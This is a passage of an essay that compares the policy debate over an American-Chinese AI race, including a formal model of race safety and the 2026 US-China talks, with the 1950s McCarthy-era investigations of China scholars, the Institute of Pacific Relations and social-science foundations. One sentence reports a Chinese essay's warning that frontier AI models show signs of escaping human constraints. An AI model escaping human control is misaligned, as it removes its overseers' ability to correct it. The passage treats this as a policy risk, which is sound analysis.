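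The main reply is that racing is dangerous too. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this danger. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. Its AI is safe with a probability equal to its care, and if the AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster. The "enmity", *e*, measures how much the teams hate losing. It ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as the disaster.

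Two teams both know that the leader is ahead by an amount *g*. If the leader takes care *x*, the follower can win by taking slightly less care than *x* − *g*, which gives it a probability of about *x* − *g* of winning safely. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *x*(1 − *e*). The follower will cut corners if *x* − *g* is larger than *x*(1 − *e*). To stay in front, the leader therefore has to limit its care to *g*/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller.

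With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a care level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%.

Both camps can use this result. It supports those who want to protect the lead, because a team that is far ahead can be careful and still win. Amodei's rule rests on the same idea. But the danger also depends on how bad each side thinks losing would be. A government that regards a Chinese victory as no better than the end of the world will take almost any risk to prevent it. The model is far too simple to give real probabilities, because it has a single finish line and a single winner, and it assumes that taking care always slows a team down.

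Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take the argument further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They assume, as supporters of a race often do, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and they argue that this makes a race self-defeating. The rival would have every reason to attack before the leader finished, the leader would be tempted to skimp on safety, and whoever controlled the finished system could overturn democracy at home. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it is confident the other will, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever the other did.

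Whether they are right depends on what the two governments believe about the risk. A president who thinks there is a 30% chance of losing control of the system should prefer mutual restraint to winning, but one who puts the chance at 1% may well prefer to win, which would make the prisoner's dilemma the better description. Trump, who has called the danger a hoax, seems much closer to the second.

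Bauschard worries that an overwhelming American lead in AI might provoke the conflict with China that it was supposed to deter. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were about to build human-level AI.

He also has a useful test for talk of "winning", which is whether a specific gap in capability is large enough to defeat American defenses and would outlast the next model release. It would be a serious danger, for example, if China could use AI to attack American infrastructure and American systems couldn't detect the attack or recover from it. Being two months behind in cyberattacks could therefore matter a lot, even though being two months behind on a general index might not matter at all.

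### Whether both countries might slow down

If both countries slowed down by the same proportion, the American lead would not shrink. It would grow when measured in time, since at half speed China would need 14 months to make what is now seven months of progress. The claim that a slowdown helps China is therefore mostly wrong if both countries keep to the slowdown.

An agreement could still shrink the American lead in two ways. First, it might cap capability rather than the speed of progress. The leader would reach the cap first and stop, and the follower could then catch up, so a long joint pause at a fixed level could erase the lead without any cheating. Second, if China did cheat, the United States would lose ground at the rate in the formula until it found out, which is why so much depends on verification. With an American pause and no copying, three months of undetected cheating would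 shorten the lead by three months.

It is also unclear whether China would agree to any limits. In September its foreign ministry rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, but Chinese leaders have kept talking about the risks. During his state visit to Washington later that month, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

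An essay in *Qiushi* doesn't bind anyone, and Beijing gains diplomatically by sounding responsible. But the party uses the journal to tell its own officials what to think, so the essay is better evidence of official concern than a speech to foreigners would be.

After the September summit, the two governments also each published a short text announcing the incident hotline and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House had said that both sides agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says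 dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

Neither text mentions slowing down, and both are vague about the hotline. As late as November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bessent expected more from the next round. In a speech on November 10, he said that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods is odd for an administration whose allies say that safety testing helps China. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation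 and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that the US had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The next day Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should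 control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing.

By early December, the written record consisted of a dialogue and a hotline, which is a start but far short of a joint slowdown.

Julian Gewirtz, a historian who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, argues that domestic safety rules may help the United States bargain with Beijing. This seems plausible, since American negotiators can hardly ask China to test its models in ways that American law doesn't require of American companies. Such rules would also reduce the American lead in AI very little.

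Lifland wants to go much further. He thinks making superintelligence safe will require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume work as slowly as they could without losing the race.

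A pause would be a convincing signal because it would shrink the American lead. By the formula above, a three-month pause would use up as much as three months of a lead of about seven. Chinese officials might take an unconditional pause by the government more seriously than they took Amodei's proposal, or they might conclude that the Americans had stopped for reasons of their own and use the time to catch up.

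## China scholars and the Institute of Pacific Relations, 1951 to 1960

In the early 1950s, people who attacked scholars and diplomats over China could point to a defeat that had already happened. Mao Zedong had proclaimed a Communist government in Beijing in October 1949 after beating Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, whom the United States had armed and financed, and American politicians began to ask who had "lost China". By contrast, nobody can know yet whether AI rules will cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

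The State Department had tried to answer such charges in advance with a White Paper of more than 1,000 pages on its China policy, published in August 1949. In it, Secretary of State Dean Acheson wrote that the result of the civil war was "beyond the control of the government of the United States". He was probably right, but his policy had just failed, and his critics took the statement as an excuse. They suspected that someone had given the government bad advice, perhaps on purpose.

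### Why the blame fell on a research institute

Anyone looking for the source of that advice would soon come to the Institute of Pacific Relations. Academics, businessmen and YMCA leaders founded it in 1925 as a private forum for the countries around the Pacific. Each member country had its own council, and by the mid-1930s even the Soviet Union had one. The Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations paid for much of the institute's work. It published a journal, *Pacific Affairs*, and hundreds of books, including a large part of the serious American scholarship on Asia.

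The Institute of Pacific Relations was a mainstream organization. Columbia University's Rare Book and Manuscript Library, in *Institute of Pacific Relations records* (2025), lists the institute's correspondents, who included John Foster Dulles, the publisher Henry Luce, three Rockefellers and Madame Chiang Kai-shek, along with the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko and Alger Hiss, later convicted of perjury for denying that he had passed documents to a Soviet agent. Barnes, in *Think Tanks and a New Order in East Asia*, studies the institute alongside the Council on Foreign Relations as a wartime think tank. Officials attended the institute's wartime conferences, nominally as private individuals.

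The institute therefore had some influence. But the United States had so few China experts that most of them had written for the institute or attended its meetings. An investigator looking for links between the institute and the State Department was bound to find them, whether or not anyone had done anything wrong.

Alfred Kohlberg, a textile importer who belonged to the institute, had been saying since 1944 that Communists were shaping its publications. In 1945 government agents found hundreds of official papers at *Amerasia*, a small left-wing magazine that shared a building and several editors with the institute. In March 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy told a Senate committee in closed session that Owen Lattimore was the top Soviet agent in the country. Lattimore, a scholar of Mongolia and Central Asia at Johns Hopkins University, had edited *Pacific Affairs* from 1934 to 1941, and President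 Franklin Roosevelt had then sent him to China as an adviser to Chiang.

When the accusation leaked, McCarthy backed away from the word "spy" and made a much weaker charge. He called Lattimore the "architect" of American policy in the Far East and asked whether Lattimore's aims were American or whether they "coincide with the aims of Soviet Russia". The committee's majority found no foundation for the charges.

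### The McCarran hearings

By the end of 1950, Chinese soldiers were killing Americans in Korea, and the Senate had authorized a new investigation of subversion. Pat McCarran of Nevada led the subcommittee that conducted it. In an account reproduced by Heritage History, the journalist John T. Flynn, a fierce critic of Lattimore, pointed out that three of the subcommittee's five members were Democrats, so the investigation was hard to dismiss as a Republican attack on a Democratic president.

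In February 1951 the subcommittee's agents seized the institute's old files from a barn in Massachusetts. The staff went through some 20,000 documents, so they could ask a witness what he had known about a colleague in 1937 and, after he answered, produce a letter he had forgotten.

The subcommittee heard 66 witnesses in public, and the testimony fills more than 5,000 pages. Much of the most damaging evidence was secondhand. Elizabeth Bentley, a former courier for Soviet intelligence, said her spy chief had told her the institute was "as red as a rose" and warned her to stay away. Alexander Barmine, a Soviet defector, said the head of Soviet military intelligence had told him in the 1930s that Lattimore was an agent. Louis Budenz, a former editor of the Communist *Daily Worker*, told a State Department investigator in 1947 that he recalled nothing to suggest Lattimore was a Communist. In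 1950 he testified that Lattimore was a secret Communist but not a spy, and he later told the subcommittee that Lattimore was both.

Karl Wittfogel, a historian of China and a former Communist, claimed that Lattimore had known about his party background and had given him a "knowing smile". Lattimore replied that if he had smiled, it was a "non-Communist smile". Wittfogel and his colleague George Taylor also made a more serious argument about the effect Lattimore had. They argued that he had harmed the free world by failing to treat the defeat of Communism as the first priority.

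Lattimore testified for thirteen days from February 26, 1952. That summer the subcommittee published its unanimous findings as *Institute of Pacific Relations. Report* (U.S. Government Printing Office, 1952). The senators called the institute "a vehicle used by the Communists" to turn American policy toward Communist goals, and Lattimore "a conscious articulate instrument of the Soviet conspiracy". By using the word "conscious", they accused him of knowingly acting as a Soviet agent. The senators also asked the Justice Department to consider perjury charges against Lattimore and the diplomat John Paton Davies.

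### Communists in the institute

The subcommittee was right that the institute had Communists in it. Frederick Vanderbilt Field, a rich heir who ran its American council in the 1930s, was close to the party for years and helped pay the institute's bills. Perhaps ten people associated with the institute turned out to be Communists.

Later evidence implicated two people who had worked for the institute. Chen Han-seng, who worked on *Pacific Affairs* in New York in the 1930s, admitted in memoirs published in 1988 that he had been spying at the time. By his account, Lattimore had asked for a Chinese assistant through the Comintern, Moscow's organization for foreign Communist parties, and Chen's superiors sent him. The institute had a Soviet council, so asking Moscow for a researcher was less strange than it sounds, and the request doesn't show that Lattimore knew he was getting a spy. In the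 1990s the US government released wartime Soviet cables deciphered by its codebreakers. They identify T. A. Bisson, who wrote on Asia for the institute, as a Soviet source.

The cables do not identify Lattimore as an agent. This isn't conclusive, because the codebreakers could read only part of the traffic. But the FBI had also pursued him for years, and William Sullivan, once one of its most senior officials, wrote in 1979 that it never found "anything substantial".

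Lattimore did have bad judgment about the Soviet Union. In 1938 he published an article that praised Stalin's purge trials, and he commented that the trials "sound to me like democracy". Newman's sympathetic biography, *Owen Lattimore and the "Loss" of China*, calls publishing it the most serious error of Lattimore's career. In 1944 he visited the labor camps at Kolyma on an official tour. He described them in *National Geographic* as a sort of frontier trading company and remarked on how well fed the prisoners looked. The anti-Communist philosopher Sidney Hook thought him a "devious and skillful follower" of the party line. But Lattimore refused when Soviet officials demanded in 1936 that *Pacific Affairs* take their side against Japan, and in 1940 he wrote that the United States should not let Russia into China.

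The evidence shows that Soviet intelligence had people inside the institute, but not that the institute was a front organization (a group that claims to be independent but is secretly run by a party or government).

### Whether the institute changed American policy

To show that the institute had helped lose China, the subcommittee needed to find a decision that officials had made on the institute's advice and that had changed the outcome of the civil war. The critics' best candidate was the embargo on arms for Chiang from July 1946 to May 1947. John Carter Vincent, who ran the State Department's Far Eastern office, had taken part in the institute's work and was skeptical of Chiang. But it was General George Marshall who imposed the embargo. He was trying to arrange a truce and wanted to put pressure on Chiang, whose armies were then much larger and better equipped than Mao's.

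In other respects the US government did roughly the opposite of what a Communist adviser would have wanted. By the White Paper's count, it gave Chiang about $2 billion in grants and credits after the war with Japan. In early 1945 American diplomats in China recommended working directly with the Communists, but Roosevelt sided with the ambassador, who opposed the idea. Chiang's government was also corrupt, printed money until it was worthless and made serious military mistakes. Historians disagree about how much each of these mattered, but few think the Institute of Pacific Relations decided the outcome of the civil war.

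### Lattimore in court

On December 16, 1952, a grand jury indicted Lattimore on seven counts of perjury. The counts concerned such things as the date of a lunch with the Soviet ambassador in 1941, whether Lattimore had looked after a White House aide's mail, and whether he had known that a contributor who wrote as "Asiaticus" was a Communist. Most of these events had happened ten to twenty years earlier. The grand jury did not charge him with lying when he denied being a Communist or a Soviet spy. Judge Luther Youngdahl noted in *United States v. Lattimore* that the subcommittee had apparently found no evidence that those denials were lies (Youngdahl, 1953).

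The first, broader count charged him with falsely denying that he had been a "sympathizer" with Communism. Youngdahl dismissed it and three others. In 1954 an appeals court agreed that "sympathizer" was too vague, since it can mean someone who feels compassion as well as someone who approves. But the court restored two counts, including the one about Asiaticus. In *United States v. Lattimore*, Prettyman (1954) wrote for the majority that Congress had every right to investigate Communist influence on the institute, and that free speech "does not include freedom to lie under oath".

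The prosecutors then obtained a second indictment accusing Lattimore of lying when he said he was not a "follower of the Communist line". They listed 25 topics and several hundred passages, written over fifteen years, in which his views had matched Moscow's. They had written their definition of "follower" after he testified.

The case against Lattimore was an attempt to prove something close to agency by counting how often he agreed with the Soviet Union. The method was weak because a scholar who writes about Asia for fifteen years will agree with the Soviet Union many times, especially if it is an American ally for four of those years. Youngdahl (1955), in *United States v. Lattimore*, objected that the charges would test Lattimore's sworn statements against all his writings for "chance parallelism" with Communism, "regardless of any deliberate intent on his part", and dismissed the indictment.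 The government appealed, but the D.C. Circuit divided evenly in *United States v. Owen Lattimore* (1955), which left the dismissal in place. Two weeks later the Justice Department dropped what remained of the case.

### The dismissed diplomats

The diplomats were easier to punish than Lattimore because the government could fire them without a trial. John Service, the son of American missionaries in China, had reported from Mao's headquarters during the war and correctly predicted that the Communists would win. In 1945 he gave copies of some of his reports to the editor of *Amerasia*. The FBI arrested him, but a grand jury refused to indict him.

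The State Department cleared Service six times between 1945 and 1951. In December 1951 a separate Loyalty Review Board, applying a stricter standard that President Harry Truman had introduced that year, found "reasonable doubt" about his loyalty. The board relied on the papers he had given to *Amerasia*. Giving them to the magazine broke the rules, but the department had long known about it. The board had no evidence that he had joined the Communist Party. Acheson dismissed him at once.

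In 1957 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Acheson had broken the State Department's own regulations by firing Service after its officials had cleared him. Justice Harlan added that the court was not concerned "with the merits" of the dismissal. Service got his job back, but the department gave him minor posts until he retired in 1962.

In 1949 Davies had suggested that the CIA covertly use several left-leaning China experts, and a witness told the subcommittee that Davies had wanted to bring Communists into the agency. Because the plan was secret, he couldn't properly explain it when questioned. In November 1954, after nine security reviews, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles dismissed him for a lack of "judgment, discretion and reliability", though nobody had found him disloyal. He moved to Peru and made furniture. Dulles had forced Vincent to retire the year before. Another China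 specialist, O. Edmund Clubb, won his appeal against a finding that he was a security risk, then retired because he could expect no serious work.

### The institute's tax exemption

In 1955 the tax authority took away the institute's tax-exempt status, alleging that it had spread "controversial and partisan propaganda" and tried to influence government policy. The institute sued and won in 1959. The final judgment rejected both allegations, according to *Institute of Pacific Relations fonds* (McCandless, Holden and Daniells, 1981), a guide to the institute's archive. But the legal battles had used up the institute's money, and it closed in 1960. Its secretary-general, William Holland, took *Pacific Affairs* to the University of British Columbia.

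The lawsuits may not have been the only cause of the institute's decline. Harvard, Columbia, Berkeley and other universities were building their own centers for Asian studies, and the big foundations had moved their money there. An institute with a clean reputation might have struggled too. But donors had a strong reason to choose Harvard over a group that senators had called a Communist vehicle, particularly while Congress was questioning the foundations about their grants. The nonprofits that the House chairmen identified to the IRS in 2026 could likewise run out of money before they win in court.

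### Why winning in court did not restore their influence

The accused tried nearly every kind of answer. Lattimore called McCarthy's charges "moonshine", wrote a book about them, *Ordeal by Slander*, and opened his 1952 testimony with an attack on the subcommittee. The senators interrupted so often that he needed three days to finish his statement. It was brave to answer at such length, but doing so also gave prosecutors the statements they later charged as perjury.

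The institute was more cooperative and lent correspondence to the FBI. In 1953 its American branch published a 94-page mimeographed reply, *Commentary on the McCarran Report on the I.P.R.* Few people who had heard about the hearings would have read it. Colleagues, including the Harvard historian John King Fairbank, also defended Lattimore, but anyone who knew enough about China to be a useful witness probably had ties to the institute, and the subcommittee treated those ties as grounds for suspicion.

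The court victories came late and settled very little. Youngdahl found the charges against Lattimore too vague to try, so no jury ever decided whether he had told the truth. Harlan ruled that Acheson had used the wrong procedure to dismiss Service. People who already distrusted the two men could say that both had escaped on technicalities. Officials who did not share that distrust still had a reason to avoid them, because they had just seen people punished for their associations.

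Lattimore kept a teaching job at Johns Hopkins, but the university closed the school of international relations he had directed. In December 1958 he spoke at Harvard about the dispute over Taiwan, then usually called Formosa, and complained that Americans were not discussing China policy. The Harvard Crimson's *Lattimore Hits American Apathy on Formosa* (1958) reports that he drew "a small crowd". In 1963 he moved to England to become professor of Chinese studies at the University of Leeds, where he taught until 1970, according to Loubere's *Inside Out* (2016). Historians of Central Asia still use his scholarship, but he had lost his role in American policy.

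### Whether the purge weakened American knowledge of Asia

Many writers have argued that the purge contributed to American failures in Vietnam. David Halberstam made the case in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), and Robert McNamara, who was secretary of defense when the war escalated, agreed in his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995). He wrote that the government had no experts on Southeast Asia to match those it had on the Soviet Union, partly because it had driven out Davies, Service and Vincent. On this view, the purged officials had watched a corrupt government lose to disciplined Communists in China and would have recognized the same thing happening in Saigon.

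McNamara had an interest in blaming his own decisions on a lack of experts. In *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argue that presidents often received gloomy and fairly accurate reports about Vietnam, and escalated anyway because they thought losing would be worse. If so, better experts would have changed little. But presidents feared losing partly because of the attacks over China, and Lyndon Johnson remembered what those attacks had done to Truman. The purge may have done more harm by making presidents afraid to lose than by leaving them uninformed.

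Overall, American knowledge of Asia grew after 1950. The new university centers, which the federal government helped fund after 1958, trained far more specialists than the institute ever had. The damage was mostly inside the State Department, where officers learned that an accurate but unwelcome report could end a career years later. This caution is hard to measure because there is no record of the cables diplomats decided not to write.

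The dismissed diplomats were not right about everything. Some of them hoped that the United States could get along with Mao if it stopped backing Chiang. In 1997 the historian Chen Jian, using Chinese sources that had become available decades later, argued that this was not possible in 1949 because Mao needed hostility to America for his revolution at home. Davies's longer-term hope, that Beijing could be separated from Moscow, proved more realistic. China and the Soviet Union had quarreled openly by the early 1960s, and in July 1971 President Richard Nixon announced that he would visit China. Within days Davies and Service, both by then over 60, testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

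## The congressional attack on social science and its funders, 1952 to 1958

The Institute of Pacific Relations had depended largely on grants from the Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations, so members of Congress who thought it had helped the Communists win China soon asked what else the foundations were paying for. Much of the foundations' money went to social science. Two House committees investigated the big foundations between 1952 and 1954. The first mostly cleared them, but the second accused them of using research and teaching to turn Americans against their own institutions.

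### Why social science was suspect

The name "social science" also hurt the field. The first committee complained that many citizens confused the "social" in it with "socialism". The confusion had some basis, since some social scientists had worked for New Deal agencies and favored economic planning.

The subjects that social scientists studied were a bigger problem. *An American Dilemma*, a 1944 study of race relations by the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, condemned segregation. The Carnegie Corporation had commissioned it, and the Supreme Court cited it in May 1954 when it ruled against segregated schools. The zoologist Alfred Kinsey, whose work depended on Rockefeller money, reported in 1948 and 1953 that adultery and homosexual experience were far more common than most Americans supposed. Voters could hate this research without connecting it to communism, but the Communist Party also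 campaigned against segregation, which made it easy to treat scholars who opposed segregation as fellow travelers.

Critics also doubted that these fields were sciences. The historian Mark Solovey, quoted in the University of Toronto's *Hampered by 'scientism?'*, says opponents saw them as ideology and politics "disguised as science". Social scientists studied subjects such as divorce and juvenile delinquency, on which nearly everyone had a view, whereas few people felt able to argue with a physicist about isotopes.

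Social scientists also depended heavily on a few donors. The first committee estimated that slightly more than 1,000 American foundations had a real endowment, and that together they held about $2.6 billion. Ford and Rockefeller held some $800 million of that. A handful of trustees, mostly in and around New York, could therefore influence what professors across the country studied. Congress could reasonably worry about that influence whether or not any of the trustees had Communist ties.

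### The Cox Committee

In April 1952 the House set up a committee under Eugene Cox, a conservative, segregationist Democrat from Georgia, to find out which foundations were spending money on "un-American and subversive activities". The committee was also to look for any other spending that went against American interests or traditions, a test so broad that it could cover almost anything a congressman disliked.

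The House committee had funding for less than six months. It sent questionnaires to more than 1,500 organizations and heard about 40 witnesses. Cox died on Christmas Eve, and a week later his colleagues published the *Final Report of the Select Committee to Investigate Foundations and Other Organizations* (1953).

The report is surprisingly mild. The members concluded that Moscow had decided some twenty years earlier to infiltrate American cultural and educational groups, and that Communists had captured "a few small foundations". They called the number of grants to Communists and sympathizers "alarming" in total but "surprisingly small" as a share of all grants. As far as they could learn, Alger Hiss had taken no official action to further the Communist cause while president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

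The Guggenheim Foundation, which gives fellowships to individuals, fared worst. Government agencies had mentioned 40 of its fellows unfavorably, and another 41 had ten or more "citations". Together, these 81 made up about 4% of its more than 2,000 fellows. A citation meant only that a person's name was in an official file or list, which did not prove that the person was a Communist.

The charge the members heard most often was that foundations were undermining capitalism. They found no deliberate support for Marxism outside the captured foundations. They distinguished between studying a subject and teaching people to believe in it, which protected research on Russia, though they wanted "meticulous screening" of the researchers. They also recalled that an official inquiry in 1915 had feared the opposite, that foundations would become tools of wealth and reaction.

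The foundations had cooperated with the committee. They admitted mistakes, and one trustee said they should operate "with glass pockets". In the end, the committee blamed them mainly for gullibility, which amounted to a limited claim that they had been manipulated. It recommended that foundations publish their accounts.

### The Reece Committee

Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, signed the report but added a note saying that the committee had lacked time and that the next Congress might continue the work. In 1953 he persuaded the House to create a new committee with himself as chairman. Time reported that he promised "the story of how Communism and socialism are financed in the U.S." and spoke of evidence of a "diabolical conspiracy".

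His research director set out the theory before most of the witnesses had spoken. *The Dodd Report to the Reece Committee on Foundations* (Dodd, 1954) argued that the foundations, universities and learned societies worked as a single system that indoctrinated students. The staff had some evidence. In a 1934 report paid for by the Carnegie Corporation, for instance, a commission of historians and educators had announced that the age of laissez-faire was ending and an age of "collectivism" was beginning. But many people thought so in 1934, when a quarter of the workforce had recently been unemployed, and they could reach that view without instructions from Moscow.

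The committee's complaints against the three big foundations went well beyond Communism. A sympathetic writer quoted in SourceWatch's *Tax-exempt foundations* credits the committee with exposing their promotion of empiricism, team research, "moral relativism", internationalism and "social engineering". The objection to empiricism was that a scholar who only counts what people do, as Kinsey did, teaches readers that there is no right or wrong about it. Social scientists who defended their work to Reece as neutral and statistical were therefore admitting to part of the charge.

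Wayne Hays, an Ohio Democrat, repeatedly interrupted the hearings. At one of them he read passages on labor and property to Thomas McNiece, Dodd's assistant, without saying who had written them. McNiece thought they closely resembled Communist literature. Hays then said that they came from encyclicals by Popes Leo XIII and Pius XI.

The trick was a little unfair, since anyone can be misled by an extract, but it showed the flaw in treating resemblance to Communist ideas as evidence of Communist influence, as the staff did. Both popes had condemned socialism as well as the treatment of workers under unrestrained capitalism. Prosecutors made the same mistake with Lattimore when they counted how often he had agreed with Moscow.

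After eight weeks, the three Republicans outvoted the two Democrats to end the public hearings and let the foundations send sworn written statements instead, according to Time's *Education*. Critics of the foundations had taken up most of the hearings, so the public had heard much less from the foundations themselves. In his statement, the Ford Foundation's president, H. Rowan Gaither, denied that the foundation had used any of its resources for subversive activities or "political purposes, propaganda, or attempts to influence legislation", The Harvard Crimson reported.

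According to Philanthropy Daily, the majority report came out in December 1954, 18 days after the Senate condemned Joseph McCarthy. All three Republicans signed it, though Angier Goodwin, who had also served on the Cox Committee, recorded strong reservations. Hays and Gracie Pfost of Idaho dissented, comparing its conclusion to "the theme of doom in a tragic opera", by which they meant that Reece had settled on it before he began.

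Congress did not punish the big foundations. Four years later, René Wormser, the Reece committee's counsel, defended the inquiry in *Foundations: Their Power and Influence*, complaining that the giant foundations "are powerful and have powerful friends". He was right about that, and who should oversee them was a good question, but Reece had obscured it by alleging a conspiracy he could not prove.

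### *The Academic Mind*

In 1955 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld of Columbia University tried to measure how much the attacks of the previous few years had frightened professors. The Fund for the Republic, an offshoot of the Ford Foundation that defended civil liberties, paid for the study. Its president, Robert Hutchins, had already said, "The entire teaching profession of the United States is now intimidated."

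That spring, 155 interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges, according to *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind* (Tiede 2022). Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens published the results as *The Academic Mind* in 1958. They built a scale of "apprehension" from seven questions. Some were about worry, such as whether a professor had ever feared that a student might pass on "a warped version" of what he had said. Others were about caution, meaning steps he had taken to protect himself.

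| Group | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Neither worried nor cautious | about half |
| Worried but not cautious | about a third |
| Worried and cautious | about a sixth |

On the question closest to self-censorship, whether they had recently toned down their writing for fear of controversy, 9% said yes.

Nobody had asked these questions before, so it is hard to say whether the figures are high or low. Two eminent reviewers disagreed about whether the book supported Hutchins. Tiede thinks Lazarsfeld had expected more fear. The survey's funder wanted to find a terrified profession, which makes the finding that half the respondents were neither worried nor cautious more believable. But the interviewers were strangers asking about politics, and a frightened professor might have told them that everything was fine. Lazarsfeld and Thielens did not dare to ask directly whether people were on the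 left, so they instead measured "permissiveness" with questions such as whether a college should fire an admitted Communist. Among social scientists, 35% would have kept a Communist professor, compared with 6% of the general public.

More permissive professors were more apprehensive, and better colleges had more permissive professors, but apprehension fell again at the very best colleges. The Harvard sociologist Samuel Stouffer, who advised on the study, suggested that administrators there did more to protect their staff. Lazarsfeld and Thielens had not measured this protection, and Lazarsfeld later wrote that it might have been a better subject for the whole study. Stouffer had personal experience of it. Although he had directed the Army's main research on soldiers' attitudes in the Second World War, officials threatened to withdraw the security clearance he needed to advise the Defense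 Department, and Harvard kept him on.

*Silence in the Classroom* (2024), a survey by the free speech group FIRE, repeated the 1955 survey's question about toning down one's writing, and 35% of faculty said yes. That is about four times the share in 1955, but fear may not explain the whole difference. An article on Bunk argues that professors now have far more writing to tone down, because they write emails and posts all day, while professors in the 1950s wrote a few letters and an occasional paper. The 1955 survey also covered only social scientists.

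### How the field kept official support

Part of the solution was a new name, the "behavioral sciences", which the psychologist James G. Miller and his colleagues at the University of Chicago began to use around 1949. Miller later said they chose it because it was neutral enough to suit both biologists and social scientists, and because they might one day need money from people who confused social science with socialism. The Ford Foundation used the name for a large program in 1951 and paid for a Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in California, where Lazarsfeld began his survey.

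The National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's new agency for funding basic research, was harder to win over. Its 1950 founding law did not mention social science, only "other sciences", according to *Social Science for What?*, the University of Toronto's summary of Solovey's 2020 history of the agency. Many of the physicists who had shaped the NSF feared that social research would provoke Congress and endanger their own budgets, according to the physicist Harvey Brooks, who later sat on its board. In the Social Science Research Council's *The Effect of Sponsorship upon Social Science Research* (1983), he quotes a 1954 board report that required eligible work to be methodologically rigorous, important to the country's welfare and defense, and "convergent with the natural sciences".

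The sociologist Harry Alpert ran the program within those limits. According to Bessmer's (2021) review of Solovey's book, Alpert's successor called the method "underdogging", which meant allying a weak cause with stronger ones. Alpert supported basic research that looked like natural science and left controversial problems to the private foundations, which Cox and Reece had just investigated. He later wrote that social science did badly in government when it stood "naked and alone" (quoted in New Books Network's *Social Science for What?*).

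He didn't wholly believe in the program he ran. *Finding Sociology in Its Funding?* (Zampieri and Bortolini, 2022) notes that he privately favored applied and interpretive work. For years his caution also brought in little money. In 1958 the social sciences got $600,000 of a research budget of $16.3 million, less than 4%. Their budget grew substantially only in the friendlier 1960s, when it rose from $2.2 million to $15.3 million and they got a division of their own.

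The armed forces were a more generous patron. Solovey's earlier book, *Shaky Foundations* (2013), treats them as one of the period's three main funders, along with Ford and the NSF. The Air Force sponsored the RAND Corporation, and Ford helped finance it. RAND began with physicists and engineers choosing weapons and tactics, then hired many economists and other social scientists, some of whom became leading thinkers on nuclear strategy. While the State Department was driving out its China experts, social scientists who could offer the Pentagon a model or a survey were gaining influence over security policy.

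### Whether politics explains the turn to measurement

Fear of Congress is at most part of the reason social scientists turned to quantitative methods. Lazarsfeld was already measuring social life as a young socialist in Vienna between the wars, where he founded a research center that a memoir published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024) calls "penniless." Around 1931, more than twenty years before Carroll Reece's congressional investigation of foundations, he and his colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed, and even timed how fast the unemployed men walked.

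Measurement also had attractions. Sampling and statistics had improved greatly, the war had produced huge surveys of soldiers, and other people could check a claim stated as a number. Hutchins had said the whole profession was intimidated, and only a survey could show that he had probably exaggerated.

Some sociologists thought their colleagues had gone too far. C. Wright Mills accused Lazarsfeld of "abstract empiricism", and Clavey's *Measuring Detachment and Discontent* discusses a 1961 interview in which Lazarsfeld was still defending himself. Solovey thinks that copying the natural sciences held social science back in the long run. His argument is persuasive for the NSF, but social scientists had other sources of money. Zampieri and Bortolini point to the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, the best-known champion of interpretation over measurement. He did his early fieldwork in Java with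 a group that the Ford Foundation sponsored, and he later joined the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Political pressure probably did not create the quantitative style, but it affected which scholars could get public money.

### What the protection cost

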